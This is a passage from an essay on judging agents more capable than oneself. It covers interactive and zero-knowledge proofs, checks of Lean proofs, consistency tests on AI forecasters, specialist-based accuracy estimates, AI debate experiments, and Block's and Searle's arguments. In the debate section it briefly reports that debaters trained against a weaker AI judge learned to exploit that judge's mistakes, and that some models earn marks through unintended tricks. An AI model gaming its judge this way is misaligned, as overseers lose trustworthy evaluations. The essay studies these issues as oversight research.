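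The theorem also sets an upper limit. A machine with enough memory to solve PSPACE problems can go through every conversation a verifier might have and calculate how often the best possible prover would succeed, so it can settle any question the verifier could settle by talking to a single prover. If a problem needs more memory than that, even an infinitely powerful agent cannot prove all the right answers to a polynomial-time verifier in this way.

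### A small sum-check

Shamir's proof depends on the sum-check protocol, in which a verifier checks the total of a very long sum without adding it up. Take the statement "x or y", where each letter is either true (1) or false (0). The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Adding its values for all four combinations of x and y gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of ways to make the statement true. A statement with 100 letters has 2^100 combinations, which is too many to add up this way.

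The prover and verifier use only remainders after division by a prime number, here 101, so −53 counts as 48. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x, after adding up the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The true formula is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the false claim. The prover sends 2x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 4.
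2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, as the new value of x. The prover's formula gives 15 and the true one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend 15.
3. The verifier asks for the formula in y when x is 7. The true formula is 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover sends 7 + y, whose values add up to 15.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 10, as the value of y. The prover's formula gives 17. The verifier puts x = 7 and y = 10 into the original formula and gets 7 + 10 − 70 = −53, which counts as 48. Since 48 is not 17, it rejects the claim.

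The prover passed every check except the last. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give a similar example to show why the verifier cannot skip the final step.

Each time, the prover had to support one false claim with another, without knowing where the verifier would test the new one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each random number had at most a 1 in 101 chance of landing where the false and true formulas agreed. The prover's overall chance of escaping detection was at most 2 in 101. In general, the chance is at most the number of letters times the highest power of any letter, divided by the prime. With 100 letters, powers no higher than 10 and a 128-bit prime, it is less than 1 in 10^35. The verifier needs 100 rounds of short checks and evaluates the formula only once.

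Checking a claim about a game takes more than counting. "I can force a win" means that there is a move for me such that, for every reply, there is another move for me, and so on. *Lecture Notes 22* shows how to turn "there is" into a sum and "for every" into a product. Repeated multiplication can make the powers so high that the prover could not send the formulas in a reasonable time. But because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, the protocol can keep replacing x² with x without changing a formula's value when x is 0 or 1.

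### What the verifier has to have

The last step of a sum-check works because the verifier has a formula it can put numbers into. Nobody has such a formula for "this battery won't last the winter" or "this is the best treatment for you". The theorem covers only claims stated with complete precision, and most of what people ask doctors and mechanics is far less precise. Some researchers hope that debate between AI systems could extend the idea to such questions.

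The verifier also needs random numbers that the prover cannot predict. A prover that knew the verifier would pick 7 could have sent a false formula that gave the true value at 7. In a sum-check, the verifier can announce each number as soon as the prover has sent its formula, but in the tests with balls and graphs the coin has to stay secret. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that any claim that has an interactive proof with secret coins also has one with public coins. The verifier does not need to trust the prover or know how it works. According to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the verifier only needs to trust its own coins.

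Finally, the prover needs enough computing power to give the proof, which can take much more than finding the answer. According to MIT, the prover's work in Shamir's protocol can be exponential in the time the original computation took. A Hex champion might correctly see that a position is winning but be unable to calculate the sums. The champion's failure to convince the verifier would not show that the claim is false or that the champion plays badly. A protocol from 2008 keeps the prover's work within a fixed power of the size of the original computation, but only for a more limited class of computations.

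### Being convinced without learning anything

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked how much knowledge a proof gives away. They held that a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of "a computation that we cannot perform ourselves". A list of random bits contains information but no knowledge in this sense, because the receiver could have produced such a list by tossing coins.

They illustrate this with a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If he could generate the possible conversations himself, each with the same probability as in a real call, the call would give him no knowledge. If he could produce the real conversation with probability 1/4, the call would give him at most two bits of knowledge. If that probability were only 1 in 2^100, the call could give him up to 100 bits, so he should make it.

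The cryptographic definition is very close to the criterion, because both depend on what the observer cannot do alone. The same message may therefore convey knowledge to one receiver and none to another. But the criterion is about what an agent has, while the definition is about what a message passes on. In the graph test, the prover's message is "you started with G", which the verifier already knew. The verifier receives no knowledge in the cryptographic sense, yet it ends up almost certain that the graphs are different and that the prover can tell them apart.

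Cryptographers call a proof "zero-knowledge" if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Aaronson notes that the verifier in the graph test gains no understanding of what makes the graphs different and cannot even convince anyone else. A record of the conversation would not work as evidence, because the verifier could have written both sides. The test is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the rules. A cheating verifier could send a third graph whose origin it doesn't know and learn something new from the prover's answer. Goldreich and colleagues designed a longer protocol that prevents this.

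A Sudoku solution conveys knowledge in the cryptographic sense, since the receiver could not have worked it out in a reasonable time. But the definition measures only the gain in what someone can compute, and that gain can be a single answer. The receiver may be no better at solving the next puzzle, like the driver who has only been told that the battery is weak.

### Showing that the prover has the answer

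Someone can prove that an answer exists without knowing it. For example, quick tests can show that a large number is not prime, and so has smaller factors, without revealing any of them. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes zero-knowledge proofs as evidence both that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it.

Cryptographers make "knows" precise by defining a proof of knowledge. A prover that has a solution must be able to convince the verifier. There must also be an efficient procedure, the knowledge extractor, that can compute a solution by running any prover that convinces the verifier with probability above a small error rate. So a prover knows a solution if someone with full control over the prover could use it to compute one.

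In Goldreich and colleagues' protocol for isomorphic graphs, the prover claims to know a renaming of the vertices that turns G into H. In each round, it sends the verifier a randomly renamed copy of G, called K. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the renaming from G to K or the one from H to K. A prover that knows the renaming from G to H can always supply either. One that doesn't can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it fails in about half the rounds.

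After the prover sends K, the extractor can ask how to get from G to K, then rewind the prover to just after it sent K and ask how to get from H to K. Applying the first renaming and then the reverse of the second turns G into H, and this combined renaming is the secret. The verifier cannot rewind the prover and gets only one answer for each K, so it never learns the secret.

The same idea works for mathematical proofs. Aaronson imagines someone who has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and is afraid that the experts will steal the credit. She writes the proof in a formal language, converts it into the solution of a puzzle and publishes the solution in thousands of encrypted pieces. The experts ask her to decrypt a few, and they repeat the process with fresh encryptions until they are almost certain that she has a proof. They learn nothing else about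 the proof except an upper limit on its length. This relies on the encryption being too hard to break.

A prover who had photographed the proof on a colleague's desk would pass just as easily. An extractor can show that she has the proof, but not how she got it or whether she could explain any of it.

### What a checked formal proof certifies

Most mathematicians who want to convince a sceptic write out the whole proof. Aaronson distinguishes two senses of "proof". The first is an explanation that gives a human reader certainty and, ideally, understanding. The second is a string of symbols in which each step follows fixed rules. Lean is a program for writing and checking proofs in the second sense. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

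An observer who cannot follow the mathematics can therefore have very good reason to believe that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel and the computer work properly. He should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses and check them, because an author could add one that assumes the result. In principle a checker could do even less work, because the PCP theorem shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that reading 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits is enough to give confidence that it is valid.

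The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so 1/0 = 0 is a theorem. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is too. A statement that uses these operations carelessly may not mean the same thing as the textbook version. A statement may also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. An agent that claims to have solved a hard problem may, by accident or design, have proved a statement with one of these flaws.

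Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Socrates' argument therefore still partly applies, but the checker has much less to do. A five-line statement may have a proof thousands of lines long, and a person who could never have found the proof may still be able to read the statement.

A checked proof also does not show that the result matters. The kernel will accept a proof of the product of two long random numbers, just as it will accept a solution to a problem that mathematicians have worked on for a century. An observer from outside the field will usually need to ask someone in it whether the result is important.

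A proof that the kernel accepts is also weak evidence that the prover understands the result. A program that tried every string of symbols in order of length, keeping those that the kernel accepts, would eventually find a proof of every provable statement. Aaronson points out that for proofs of 1,000 symbols the universe would end long before the search did, so nobody will see a long proof found this way. But the program could find short proofs, and cleverer searches can find longer ones. So even an observer who is certain that a proof is correct has to ask how the agent found it before judging whether the agent understands it.

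## What can be tested when nobody can check the answers?

Many questions have no proof or later outcome to settle them. When a court keeps a suspect in jail until his trial, for example, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. An observer testing an agent on such questions has no ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the agent. The observer can still look for contradictions among the agent's answers, ask other sources, have specialists rule out some answers, or let a second agent argue against the first.

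### Answers that contradict one another

Suppose an agent gives a 60% probability that a new drug will win approval next year, a 70% probability that the maker's share price will double if it does, and a 55% probability that both will happen. The first two numbers imply that the third should be 42%, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. An observer who knows nothing about drugs can see that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though not which one.

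The contradiction would cost the agent money if it treated its probabilities as fair prices. An opponent could make three trades with it:

- Sell the agent a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen, for 55 cents.
- Buy a ticket that pays $1 if the drug wins approval and the share price doubles, for 70 cents, which the agent refunds if there is no approval.
- Buy a ticket that pays 70 cents if the drug wins approval, for 42 cents.

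The opponent has now spent 57 cents more than he has received. If the drug wins approval, the first two tickets cancel out and the third pays him 70 cents. If it doesn't, he gets a refund of 70 cents. Either way he makes 13 cents, which is the gap between 0.55 and 0.42.

A consistency check tests whether an agent's answers fit one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such checks on AI systems that outperform people. Software testers already had a similar method, but mostly for cases where the right answer was hard to get but not beyond human knowledge.

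Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). People can't say what rating a given position deserves, but they know that some pairs of positions deserve the same one. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. The team rotated or reflected 200,000 random positions of this kind, and Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but it put Black's chance at 0% after that move was made.

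A chess novice can recognise these mistakes without understanding chess better than Leela. The mistakes show that an agent far ahead of the observer can still be badly wrong about particular cases.

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 against four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Rewording a question must not change the answer. A forecast of the men's 100-metre world record must not get slower in later years. The probability that two events both happen must be the same whichever event the calculation starts from. GPT-4 broke the first rule by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of tests, the second in 12.5%, the third in 16.0% and the fourth in 58.8%. The last figure is not quite comparable, because for that rule the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two calculated probabilities, so any gap above 0.04 counted.

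In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. We can tell that something has gone wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision in any of them.

### Why a consistently wrong agent passes

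A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all the chess tests, and a program that denied everybody bail would never favour a suspect for having committed more crimes.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the general reason with a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. An opponent has no way to make a guaranteed profit from a set of probabilities if and only if some probability distribution fits them all, whether or not it is the right one. If an agent gives the drug a 10% chance of approval, the share price a 20% chance of doubling after approval, and both together a 2% chance, its answers are consistent, even if the true figures are 60%, 70% and 42%. Andrews points out that once the answers pass the full test, no other test of their rationality can reject them.

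Consistent forecasters might still tend to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, with forecasters built on eight language models and questions whose answers had since become known. They ran ten kinds of check and compared the size of the contradictions with the forecasting error. For the product rule in the drug example, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, it was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were if anything less accurate.

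Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When they adjusted one forecaster's answers to remove certain contradictions, it did better on checks for those contradictions, but not reliably better on other checks or in predicting events. They also note that a forecaster could pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. That forecaster would fail the product rule check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

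More recent results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that most of the models it tested already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found larger problems with a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches and answered each question separately. The probabilities it gave for an event and for the opposite outcome typically added up to about 0.2 above or below 1.

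Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the forecasts. A language model without special training removed every contradiction they measured but raised the forecasting error by 4%. A purely mathematical adjustment also removed them all, and it lowered the error by 2.8%. The most accurate forecasts, though not the most consistent, came from a model they had trained on both past outcomes and consistency, which also read the forecaster's reasoning. It lowered the error by 9.3% but left some contradictions. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

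Correct probabilities are always consistent, so training a forecaster to be accurate should tend to remove contradictions. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training only on outcomes had this effect. Training only for consistency does not make a forecaster more accurate in the same way.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

An observer might instead check whether other sources agree. Suppose two doctors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. If one says yes, that multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the other independently says yes too, the two answers together multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16. Starting from even odds, the first opinion raises the probability to 80% and the second raises it to 94%. But if the second doctor only repeats what the first one says, the probability stays at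 80%, and a third doctor who repeats it doesn't change that.

Goldman makes the argument with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be the claim in question, X the guru and Y a follower. Learning that both believe H multiplies the odds on H by the product of two ratios:

- the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes H if H is false
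- the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false.

A follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 / 1 = 1 and his opinion adds nothing, even though he is exactly as reliable as the guru. The follower doesn't have to agree every time for this to hold. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

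Many real cases fall between copying and full independence. Suppose the second doctor copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, with 80% accuracy. She then agrees 90% of the time when the first doctor is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the shared answer is right by 1.5, which raises the combined factor from 4 for the first opinion alone to 6 for both.

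A majority can therefore have the weaker case. If a guru and eleven followers say yes, and two independent experts of equal accuracy say no, the odds favour the two experts by 16 to 4. To count opinions properly, an observer needs to know how people reached them. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement would carry some weight if that expert had run a separate experiment, or had listened to the first expert's reasons and looked for objections that the first had missed.

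The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that observers could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

How often two sources agree doesn't by itself show whether they are independent. Two independent sources with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, since they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Two sources will agree on every question if both are always right, but also if one is inaccurate and the other copies it.

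This matters for AI systems because people often use one language model to mark another's answers. Asking the same model repeatedly helps somewhat. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, its error fell by 6.6%, presumably because some of the random variation cancelled out. But averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, and a different model may make it too. Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of a candidate's right answers, but also 90% of its wrong ones because the two models share misconceptions. The judge's approval is then no evidence that an answer is right, however accurate the judge is on answers from other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues on a related bias, which found that strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time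 but tended to favour their own output.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can answer a question, but several people each know part of the subject. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient, yet be quite sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

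The method uses multiple-choice questions, with one specialist for each option. For every question, the examiner picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A yes gives the examiner the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong option. Because the examiner picks the specialist at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

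The examiner then counts how often the AI system chose an option that a specialist ruled out. Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of these questions on which its answer was not ruled out.

1. If the system is right, no specialist rules out its answer.
2. If it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so the chance that the specialist ruled out that one is 1 / (K − 1).
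3. The share of its answers that specialists rule out is therefore 1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1).
4. Rearranging gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, A = 3q − 2. Suppose specialists have ruled out one option on each of 300 questions, and the system chose the ruled-out option on 30 of them. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 70%, because the specialists catch about one wrong answer in three, so 30 caught errors suggest about 90 in all. A system that guessed at random would choose about 75 ruled-out options, which correctly gives an estimate of 25%.

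The estimate is less precise than one from an answer key. Its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n for n questions, so here the standard error is about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if the examiner knew all 300 answers. Matching that precision would take 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many questions, or about 1,157. But 300 noes would normally come with about 100 yeses, since a randomly chosen specialist has a one in four chance of being responsible for the right option. Combining the two kinds of judgment, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduces the standard error to about 3.4 points.

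Yin and colleagues tried the method on several standard tests. On questions from a medical licensing exam, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as its score on the full answer key. The method did less well on a set of Japanese company reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries. Ruled-out options alone gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points in a single run, while known answers gave 19.4%.

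The researchers generated the yeses and noes in these experiments from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show that a real cardiologist can reliably rule out heart disease. If specialists wrongly ruled out the correct option in only 2% of their noes, they would on average reject 11.2% instead of 10% of the answers from a system that is 70% accurate, and the examiner would estimate its accuracy at 66%.

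The method also gives little information about any one answer. In the example with four options, an answer that survives has a 78% chance of being right, up from 70%. But the criterion is about reliability over a domain, and to judge that, an observer needs an overall accuracy figure. The method can supply one because the four specialists could together identify the correct option if the examiner put each question to all of them. It doesn't work for questions outside everyone's field, or for questions that nobody can turn into a list of options.

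### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either. The judge might be a person or a weaker AI model. They hoped that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI system.

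In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judgments in all. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

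Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The result supports debate over consultancy, but the five experiments averaged about a hundred judgments each, which is too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than the 50% expected from guessing.

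Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this claim has little support. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges did not benefit as consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges gave no significant improvement. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which fits Goldman's point about independence.

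In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. A judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the researchers could check the solutions automatically. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying right solutions and another for identifying wrong ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

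| Task | Debaters, with share solved alone | Judge, with share solved alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

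The three large gains were statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two results were not distinguishable from zero. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of trusting it. A critic of a computer program might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that one case. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same five pairings it is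 meant to explain.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the text that the questions were about. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when only the debaters could see the text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation. Kenton and colleagues found that year that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no extra information.

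Debaters who can quote a hidden text give the judge new evidence, which is easier than helping the judge assess evidence it already has. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. An observer facing an agent that simply understands more is often in this harder position, because the observer has all the evidence but doesn't know how to interpret it.

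Training the debaters may change the results again. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate were less likely to earn high marks through unintended tricks than models trained with a standard AI feedback method. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

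## When does success come from something other than understanding?

An observer may be certain that an agent's answers are right and still doubt that the agent understands them. A pocket calculator can instantly multiply any two five-digit numbers, which its owner cannot do. The sufficiency claim implies that the calculator understands multiplication better than its owner does, which hardly anyone believes.

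An encyclopedia is easier to dismiss as a case of understanding. It contains thousands of dates and distances that its owner could not supply, but no answers to questions its editors did not foresee, so it lacks the skill with new questions that Goldman requires of an expert. The calculator does better on this requirement, since nobody stored the product of those two numbers in it.

People, too, can know more than an observer without understanding more. Goldman compares choosing between experts to being a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror can check who was at the scene and ask for eye tests to find out whether each witness had the opportunity and the ability to see the crime.

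An agent can sometimes answer questions that an observer can't because it has an information advantage, meaning that it has facts the observer lacks. For example, a woman who saw a robbery from a bus stop can say what colour the car was, how many men got out and which way they ran. A juror at the trial can't answer these questions from his own knowledge, but he could if he had been waiting for the same bus. Her information advantage doesn't make her any better at understanding robberies. Doctors usually also have an information advantage over their patients, because they have seen the scan. But most patients who looked at the scan would see only grey shapes, so the doctor must have something besides access to the scan.

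### A table that beats grandmasters

An endgame tablebase is a stored list of chess positions with few pieces left, together with the result of perfect play from each. A program builds it backwards:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move is already checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
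4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

Tables now record the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. To play, a program looks up the positions it could move to and chooses the one with the best result. In 1977 a computer used such a table to defend with a rook against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had a queen. The ending was known to be a win for the queen, but Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed.

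The table worked without plans or principles because somebody had already computed the answer to every question it could be asked.

### Block's conversation machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that would look up its replies in a conversation, as a chess program looks up endgame moves in a tablebase. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

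His machine relies on a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output. A large team of programmers considers everything a person could type as an opening remark and writes a sensible reply to each, perhaps the one that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. They then consider everything the person could type next, and so on, until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. The machine only has to find its place in the list. Block's argument runs as follows:

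1. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing.
2. So programmers could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
3. A machine that looked up those replies would have the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour, whatever anyone typed.
4. That machine would have no intelligence of its own.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

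Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". One objection to step 4 is that programmers supply the intelligence of every computer program. Block answers that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have theirs no matter what their parents taught them. But if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to the same remark.

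Block also describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other's board, so the two are playing each other. Anyone watching one board would take him for a genius. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is speaking at the other end. That person hears the question, whereas Block's programmers finish their work before the conversation begins.

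Block does not require intelligent beings to be built like us. If Martians wrote for our journals and we enjoyed their films, he would count them as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claims only that at least one way of producing such behaviour does not count as intelligence. He admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" of information processing.

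*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument on the ground that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. A judge might try to show this by asking the machine about this morning's news, which the programmers could not have foreseen. Block answers that an intelligent person can be out of touch, so the programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. That deals with news, but a judge could also teach the castaway a new card game and then play it. The programmers would need to have foreseen every game that anyone could explain in an hour. There are only finitely many such games, so this is possible in principle, and the argument then depends on whether possibility in principle is enough.

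### How large the table would have to be

Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges, and at each one the judge chooses among 1,000 possible remarks. There are 1,000^20 = 10^60 possible sequences of remarks. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so a table that used one atom for each sequence would need the atoms of about ten billion Earths. Each further exchange multiplies the number of sequences by 1,000.

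The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses this growth to argue against Block. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test cannot guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing can show, with a tiny chance of error, that the machine isn't a lookup table.

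His argument begins with sampling. If an agent could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well in at least 75 of 100 chosen at random would be less than about 1 in 500, and more tests would lower that chance further. An agent that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of the conversations that nobody tried. A table would have to store replies for that share, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length.

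Shieber then asks how much any table could store. Quantum theory suggests that nothing smaller than about 10^−35 metres across could hold a bit. He divides the accessible universe into cells of that size, rounds up generously, and gets a limit of 10^200 bits. The number of possible messages exceeds this once a message carries about 670 bits, because 2^670 is greater than 10^200. English carries about one bit per letter, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. The physics of black holes gives a stricter limit of 10^120 bits, which would reduce the length to about 80 words. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, messages of about 800 words would be enough to exceed the limit.

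Block had considered the objection that his machine was too big. According to Shieber, he responded by adding the condition that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, and pointed out that a behavioural test can't check this condition because it concerns the machine's internal workings. Shieber replies that we can tell from behaviour whether the condition holds if we assume only that the machine fits inside the universe.

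This seems a good answer to the pure lookup table, provided that the judge's remarks are unpredictable. If a judge sticks to a topic that the programmers have prepared, a small table will do. Shieber notes that an outsider can't tell from a transcript whether this happened, which is also true of the graph test. He also gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the chess moves. The judge has to prevent this trick by cutting the connection, because the size of the universe doesn't rule it out.

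Ruling out a table also does not show that the agent understands. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument and allows that another argument against the test might succeed.

### Whether efficiency is a sign of understanding

Aaronson also accepts that a lookup table could imitate a person. In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, he imagines one that contains a person's responses to every question anyone could ask within a million years. He concludes that people who think a computer could never simulate a brain should argue about complexity, meaning the time and memory a task requires, rather than about whether a suitable program exists.

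Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and say that a compact program could hold a good conversation only if it had something like concepts and the ability to reason, because it would have no room for ready-made replies. On this view, efficiency distinguishes understanding from looking up answers. Aaronson finds the idea very interesting but is reluctant to rest such a weighty conclusion on it.

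Multiplication shows why the idea is attractive. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10^20 entries. The method taught in school needs only the products of single digits and a page of instructions, because it exploits the way our number system works. A small program that gives correct answers across a huge domain has to exploit some regularity like this.

Efficiency does not seem to be enough for understanding. A pocket calculator uses the structure of arithmetic efficiently, but it can't do anything else with that structure, such as recognise when a problem calls for multiplication.

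### The Chinese room

In John Searle's thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules, copies out other characters and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written. As an argument:

1. By following the rules, the man does everything that a computer running the same program would do.
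2. He does not come to understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would come to understand it.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's rulebook can be any program, however sophisticated or compact. Unlike Block's argument, his doesn't need a gigantic table, so Shieber's calculation doesn't affect it. Shieber sets Searle's argument aside because he thinks it rests on an article of faith, that nothing which merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent.

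The best-known objection, the systems reply, denies step 3. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the systems reply say this would show only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that something in the process still might.

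Picturing a man leafing through a book also makes the program seem simpler than it could be. If producing one character took 100 billion steps, and the man did one a second without sleeping, he would need more than 3,000 years to write that character. Our sense that nothing in the room understands comes from imagining a much smaller program that he could run much faster. This makes the intuition less reliable, though it doesn't refute Searle.

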